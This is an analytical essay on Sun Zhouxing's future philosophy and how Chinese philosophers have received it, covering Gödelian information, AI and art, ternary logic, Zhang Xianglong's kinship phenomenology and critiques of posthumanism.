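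Shannon information is named after the engineer Claude Shannon, who showed in 1948 how to measure information in bits. If a source sends messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, each message carries an average of H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a coin that always lands heads carries none. Shannon deliberately left meaning out, so a love letter and a string of random characters can contain the same number of bits.

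Gödelian information is supposed to be what this measure misses. It belongs to continuous, biochemical processes in living bodies, and Sun describes it as information of lived experience, such as art, philosophy and non-technical knowledge. He called the idea the best defence of natural humans that science and technology have produced. The name refers to Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, with rules a machine could follow, leaves some true statements unprovable.

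The theorem gives the idea less support than the name suggests. To see that one of Gödel's unprovable statements is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and people have no general method for knowing that. Continuity doesn't put something beyond computers either. Engineers can rebuild a continuous signal from separate samples if they take them often enough, and noise limits how much detail the signal holds. A better defence is that a recording or simulation of a living process is not that process, so simulated grief might hurt nobody, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet.

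*AI时代认知外包，孙周兴：预感感知未来时，如何教和学？* (上观新闻, 2026) reports that Sun also spoke at Fudan about "cognitive outsourcing". People who hand their reading and writing to machines can do far more than before, but he fears their brains will shrink. He wants them to hold on to questioning, imagination and presentiment, and called art and philosophy humanity's last refuge.

### Can AI surpass humans in everything and still leave a remainder?

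By November, the refuge looked less safe. On the day of Su's interview, mathematicians at Anthropic announced that they had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. Sun told Su that AI will inevitably surpass humans in every respect, in body as well as intellect, "unless we decide to stop it". He no longer believed that AI merely recombines existing material. He was willing to call it a "living body" in the sense that it produces variations its makers did not plan. He also reasoned that if unexpected change counts as art, AI makes art.

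In the same conversation he said that AI still cannot replace human emotion, life experience and embodied memory. The two statements are compatible if the first is about what AI can do and the second is about what humans experience. For example, a machine might write a better elegy than any human poet without ever having lost anyone.

But if only the experience is beyond AI, as this solution holds, then AI can still produce the finished poem, and readers who want good poems can get them from a machine. Sun's advice to artists makes this problem worse. He told Su that they should compete in ideas instead of technique, and that it doesn't matter whether they carry out an idea by hand or with AI. But the idea is the part of an artwork that is easiest to put into words, and words are easy to digitize. Sun is also planning an exhibition of paintings by humans and by AI, without labels showing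 who made which. If visitors cannot tell, he will have shown that the remainder does not lie in anything they can see.

His remarks on consciousness are more problematic. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, on the 37th move in a game that the program AlphaGo won against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals watching took the move for a mistake. Sun said nobody could explain it if AI had no consciousness. But it can be explained by how AlphaGo worked. The program searched through possible continuations and used neural networks to estimate which positions were winning, and the search favoured a move that human players would hardly ever choose. Sun also suggested that if self-consciousness is feedback on one's own behaviour, AI has it. By that definition, self-consciousness doesn't require a living body, which weakens the case for Gödelian information. He admitted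 he had not thought the matter through, and doubted whether humans are entitled to judge something that may be tens of thousands of times more powerful than they are.

He was clearer about the practical questions. He rejected technology executives' assurance that new jobs will replace the old ones, arguing that this time machines are taking over nearly everything. Someone will have to support the unemployed and redistribute wealth, which brings back Marx's question of ownership. People will also need help filling what he calls an "age of long life and boredom" (长生无聊时代). He intends to write on philosophical counselling and therapy, and expects a revival of handicraft within five to ten years.

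### From binary to ternary

Sun's newest proposal is that civilization should move from binary to ternary. He told Su that binary thinking allows only yes or no, while people often have to say "I don't know". He had already raised the subject at Fudan and was about to publish an article on it. The proposal partly resembles his older "non-identical thinking" about dualities, but the third value is new.

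It combines two things that are easily confused. One is a number system with three digits. Engineers at Moscow State University built a working ternary computer, Setun, in 1958, and Sun is right that binary is not naturally the best choice. If efficiency is measured by multiplying the number of digits needed by the number of symbols each digit can take, the result is about five per cent lower for base three than for base two. However, a binary machine can compute anything a ternary one can, since two binary digits can encode one ternary digit. If Nicolelis is right, ternary machines would not capture lived experience either, because they are also digital. Sun mentioned Conway's Game of Life as evidence that algorithms can produce lifelike variety, but each cell in that game has only two states.

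The other is a logic with three truth values, which ordinary computers already run. Many databases return "unknown" when an entry is missing. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz introduced a third value around 1920 for statements about the future that are not yet true or false, such as whether he would be in Warsaw on a certain day next year. Sun could use it for his own prediction that AI will surpass humans in everything, which would have this third value as long as people can still decide to stop.

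## How Chinese philosophers have received it

Web and news searches for the *Prelude*'s title return no reviews. Philosophers may well have reviewed it in the Chinese academic literature, much of which is in subscription databases that these searches miss. Wang and Wang discuss Sun's programme at length but mention the *Prelude* only once, in a list of the trilogy, and take their evidence from his other works.

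One of the two, Hongjian Wang, had already written on the subject of Sun's subtitle. *Nihilismus zwischen traditioneller Metaphysik und Post-Metaphysik* (2022) is a critical study of Heidegger's verdict that Nietzsche was the last metaphysician. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Heidegger reached this verdict partly because he thought nihilism and metaphysics were two aspects of the same thing. The abstract doesn't mention Sun. But if Heidegger was right, nihilism cannot lead anyone out of metaphysics, and Sun would have to explain why his active nihilism is an exception.

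### Readers of the later books and the translations

*The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* has had more attention. Zhaonong Wang, who co-wrote Wang and Wang, published an eleven-page review of it in the journal *Eksistenz* in 2024, titled "Technological Domination and the Twofold of Human Existence". The "Twofold" takes up Sun's old theme of duality. Jiang's article in *Xinmin Weekly* mostly relayed Sun's arguments. It added Stephen Hawking's warning that robots would wipe out humanity within a century, and ended by asking what philosophy can do at such a moment. Sun has also published a book in German, *Logos, Tao und Ereignis*, on Heidegger and future thinking. PhilPeople lists a 2025 notice of it in the *Philosophische Rundschau* by Karl Kraatz, a Heidegger scholar based in Hangzhou.

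Much of this discussion comes from people and venues close to Sun. Hongjian Wang teaches at Zhejiang University, where Sun heads the Institute for Future Philosophy. *Eksistenz* was subtitled "Philosophical Hermeneutics and Intercultural Philosophy" for its first two years and is now subtitled "Journal for Future Philosophy". Its 2026 call for papers lists another Zhejiang philosopher, Lei Shi, as editor of a special section on art, technology and embodiment. The praise may be sincere, but it is poor evidence of what Chinese philosophers in general think of the programme.

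People with no stake in Sun's future philosophy also use his translations. Yu Mingfeng 余明锋, who wrote the 2020 essay on the last man in *Wenhui Bao*, quotes *Zarathustra* in Sun's version, with slight changes. Yu notices that the last men say they have "invented" happiness, where one might expect "discovered". He explains that a life without pain is not the natural human condition, so the last men need cleverness and technical means to get it, including a little poison for pleasant dreams and a larger dose for a pleasant death. This reading would suit Sun's argument about technology well, but Yu cites him only as a translator. Artists, however, know Sun as a thinker. Su calls him the philosopher most familiar to the art world and credits him as the first to propose the framework of future philosophy.

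### The individual and the family

Wang and Wang call Sun's approach to Heidegger "contemporary" and Zhang Xianglong's "Chinese". Sun and Zhang both belong to the first generation of Heidegger scholars in China, who began work in the 1980s and 1990s. Zhang, who died in 2022, wanted to connect Heidegger with Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. He took from both the idea that philosophy is about horizons, the backgrounds against which things appear and which never become objects themselves. In *Heidegger and the Chinese Tian Dao* he interpreted *tian dao*, the Way of Heaven, through Heidegger's *Ereignis*. He declined to treat it as an ultimate reality in the usual sense, and to that extent he was as post-metaphysical as Sun.

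Zhang first compared Heidegger with the Daoists, but soon turned to Confucianism, where he found what he considered the most basic human experience, the love between parents and children. He called his study of it a "phenomenology of kinship affection" (亲亲现象学) and built a philosophy of the family on it. Parents and children live at different points in time, but Zhang held that they belong to a single structure in which each needs the other. For instance, a woman may understand what her mother did for her only when she nurses her own first baby, perhaps just as her mother begins to need care. Zhang described this kind of time as "wholly cyclical". He thought Western phenomenologists had hardly noticed it, though Emmanuel Levinas had touched on it.

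Heidegger had not noticed it either. In his early work he classed the home with inauthentic life, in which people do as others do. Later he valued the home much more and used the hearth as an image of being itself. Zhang objected that this is a home for being in which kinship plays no part.

Zhang distinguished the individual, the family and the collective in modern society, and regarded the family as the most fundamental. Wang and Wang see this as an indirect criticism of Sun's individualism. They infer this from Zhang's position and don't report that he ever wrote against Sun. The criticism has some force. Sun makes individual existence a precondition for future philosophy, but individuals first depend on other people to raise them and teach them to speak. Zhang could also point out that people with small children and ageing parents rarely complain of the boredom that Sun expects longer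 lives to bring.

Sun could answer that the family, as a tradition, may not survive the technological age. Zhang's cycle depends on people being born, growing old and dying, and biotechnology may alter all three. An older Chinese objection comes from Lu Xun, who translated the prologue of *Zarathustra* and wrote "A Madman's Diary" (1918) to expose the harm done by the Confucian family system. Readers like him valued Nietzsche for giving individuals a reason to refuse what their families demanded, and a philosophy that starts from filial piety has to allow for that refusal.

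Sun Xiangchen, whose *On the Family* (2019) Wang and Wang cite, takes a middle position. He holds that modern Chinese people need both the individual and kinship as foundations. Sun Zhouxing could accept this and still keep his own method of holding two sides apart.

### What the two approaches share

Wang and Wang find that Sun and Zhang both begin with life as people experience it before they theorize about it, reject linear time, and look for a method other than that of the sciences. Wang and Wang add that the child's experience of filial love and the individual's experience of creating something are both forms of resistance to a technologized society.

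Sun and Zhang agree less about time than they seem to. Wang and Wang note that Sun also writes about space, and that he treats time as one part of life experience, while Zhang leaves it unclear whether time or life experience is the foundation. They do not mention a larger difference. In Zhang's cycle a position passes from one person to the next, as the child becomes a parent, whereas in Nietzsche's eternal recurrence, on which Sun relies, the same person lives the same life again. Someone without children can still ask whether he would live his life again, but he cannot continue Zhang's cycle.

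On method, Wang and Wang cite a 2010 article in which Sun asked whether thought without inference can still be called philosophy. He finds three such ways of thinking in Heidegger: existential reflection, poetic thinking and divine thinking. He thinks all three rest on a hidden duality. In *The Reasons for an Active Life* he turns duality into a general strategy, which he considers indispensable today.

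Suppose a forester sees a forest as so many cubic metres of timber, and a woman who has walked there since childhood sees something else. Someone following Sun's strategy would accept both descriptions and not ask which one gives the real forest. This is a sensible defence against people who think only the cubic metres are real. But the strategy gives no way to decide between incompatible demands, such as when the forester wants to fell the forest and the woman wants it left standing. To settle such a conflict, people need reasons they can weigh against each other, and a philosophy that avoids inference can't easily supply them.

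Wang and Wang conclude that the work of Sun and Zhang shows Heidegger's phenomenology to be universally valid. Their evidence supports only the more modest claim that two philosophers outside Europe found Heidegger fruitful. One concluded that philosophy should begin with the individual and the other with the family, so Heidegger's method does not settle the question.

### Can Sun defend natural humans without a human nature?

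Hong Tao's 洪涛 review *生命，还是生命的技术—权力化？* poses a sharper challenge to Sun's position. It discusses Yu Mingfeng's 2022 book *Reduction and Infinity* (《还原与无限》), which covers the philosophical questions of the technological age and devotes one of its three parts to Nietzsche. Hong doesn't mention Sun, but he uses very similar terms and reaches a different conclusion.

Hong begins with the *Iliad*. A warrior may kill his enemy but may not deny him a funeral, because part of a human being lies beyond the reach of weapons. Achilles angers the gods by keeping Hector's body. Hong finds a similar thought in the Confucian philosopher Xunzi, who wrote that force can make people speak or fall silent but cannot change their intentions. Iron swords made killing more efficient but still could not reach this inner core. Hong argues that modern technology differs from all earlier technology because it has begun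 to enter the core.

Hong blames philosophers for preparing the way for technological enhancement. Rousseau located human nature in freedom and the capacity for self-improvement, which Hong takes to mean that humans have no fixed nature. Nineteenth-century thinkers inferred that people could remake human nature by changing society, and their successors hope to do so with biotechnology and microelectronics. Hong places Nietzsche in this line because Nietzsche called the human being an animal that is not yet fixed. He grants that Nietzsche did not want technological enhancement, but thinks the doctrine of the overman cannot rule it out.

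Hong's other objection is political. The few people who control technology can easily think of themselves as overmen and dismiss anyone who works from nine to six and is glad of a pay rise as a last man greedy for happiness. The last men then do the suffering that the overmen talk about. Hong replies that the last man is at least still human, and that someone who can eat, work, fall in love and feel the seasons change has a starting point for resisting technological rule.

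Sun wants to defend natural humans too, and in his Fudan lecture he welcomed Gödelian information because it seemed to help. But he prefers the existence line of Western philosophy, which gives human beings no fixed essence, and this makes it hard to say what is wrong with altering them. His term "natural humans" describes a condition that people have been in until now, and it doesn't follow that they ought to stay in it. He could say that people may cherish what history has produced, as they cherish a language, without believing it eternal. That is a good reason only for those who do cherish it, not for someone who would rather be altered.

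Hong has an answer for that person, but it relies on a metaphysical human nature, which he explicitly separates from anything geneticists could find. He therefore has to restore a permanent ground of the kind Nietzsche thought was gone, and his review does not show how to do so.

### Has the posthuman age arrived?

Wei Meng 魏蒙 and Ma Delin 马得林 (2026) question how much technology has changed human beings so far. In *技术现象学视域下赛博格生存的考察*, published in the June issue of the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, they argue that the posthuman age has not yet arrived. Their view opposes Sun's, but they do not name him in the text or references, so the article is not a reply to him.

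They use "cyborg" to mean a human being with a technologically enhanced mind or body. They date the cyborg way of life from 2003, when the online virtual world Second Life opened, and describe three stages. First, search engines changed how people know things. Then smartphones made enhancement constant. Now generative AI does part of the writing and thinking, so the human user becomes one module in a larger system.

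Wei and Ma accept all this but reject the phrase "posthuman age". Theorists such as Donna Haraway and Katherine Hayles used "posthuman" for a way of looking at how humans and technologies develop together. Adding "age" implies that this development is complete. Wei and Ma argue that it is not complete in daily life, because new inventions still depend on the digital media of the previous period. The Rabbit R1, a pocket AI device released in 2024, did little that a phone's voice assistant could not. Driverless taxis in Beijing and Wuhan met with safety complaints and boycotts by taxi drivers.

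They also deny that philosophers need a new account of existence. They argue that virtual space is still a metaphor, a place where people can think but not live, and that AI systems are not subjects, because they run on instructions and serve human purposes. Programs that imitate the dead sound mechanical as soon as a conversation requires tact or a kind lie.

The last example, awkward conversation, is no longer a useful guide to what AI can do. Wei and Ma submitted the article in May 2025, eighteen months before mathematicians at Anthropic announced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof doesn't refute the claim that AI serves human purposes, since people wanted the problem solved.

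Sun could concede that the posthuman age is incomplete, because he also places the new human form in the future, but he would disagree about daily life. He told Su that people spent 0.01 per cent of their time online in 1981, when he was a student, and more than 60 per cent in 2024. The second figure looks too high. Even if he meant waking hours, 60 per cent is nearly ten hours a day, and surveys of internet users usually find between six and seven. Half his figure would still be an enormous change. Sun also observed that writing, images and sound, which used to be separate media, are now a single digital medium.

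Wei and Ma take the continued dominance of digital media as evidence that nothing fundamental has happened since the smartphone. Sun considers that dominance the fundamental change and dates its beginning to 1948, when Shannon published his theory of communication and Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from their different starting points, and both sides could be right about the period they have in mind.

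Wei and Ma are closer to Sun on nihilism. They describe people who pursue a perfect version of themselves and find each new version lacking because it doesn't have the next technology. Eventually the pursuit bores and exhausts them, and nothing seems to matter. This supports Sun's view that nihilism and technological domination are part of one crisis, and it shows how technological domination can contribute to nihilism.

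Wei and Ma recommend nostalgic styles such as vaporwave as a remedy. Vaporwave's makers distort old recordings and reuse computer graphics from the 1980s and 1990s, and Wei and Ma think such work slows people down and revives the imagination. Sun hopes for a return to handicraft because he believes people's hands are losing their abilities in the virtual world. His remedy at least takes people away from the screen for a while, whereas most vaporwave reaches its listeners through the internet.
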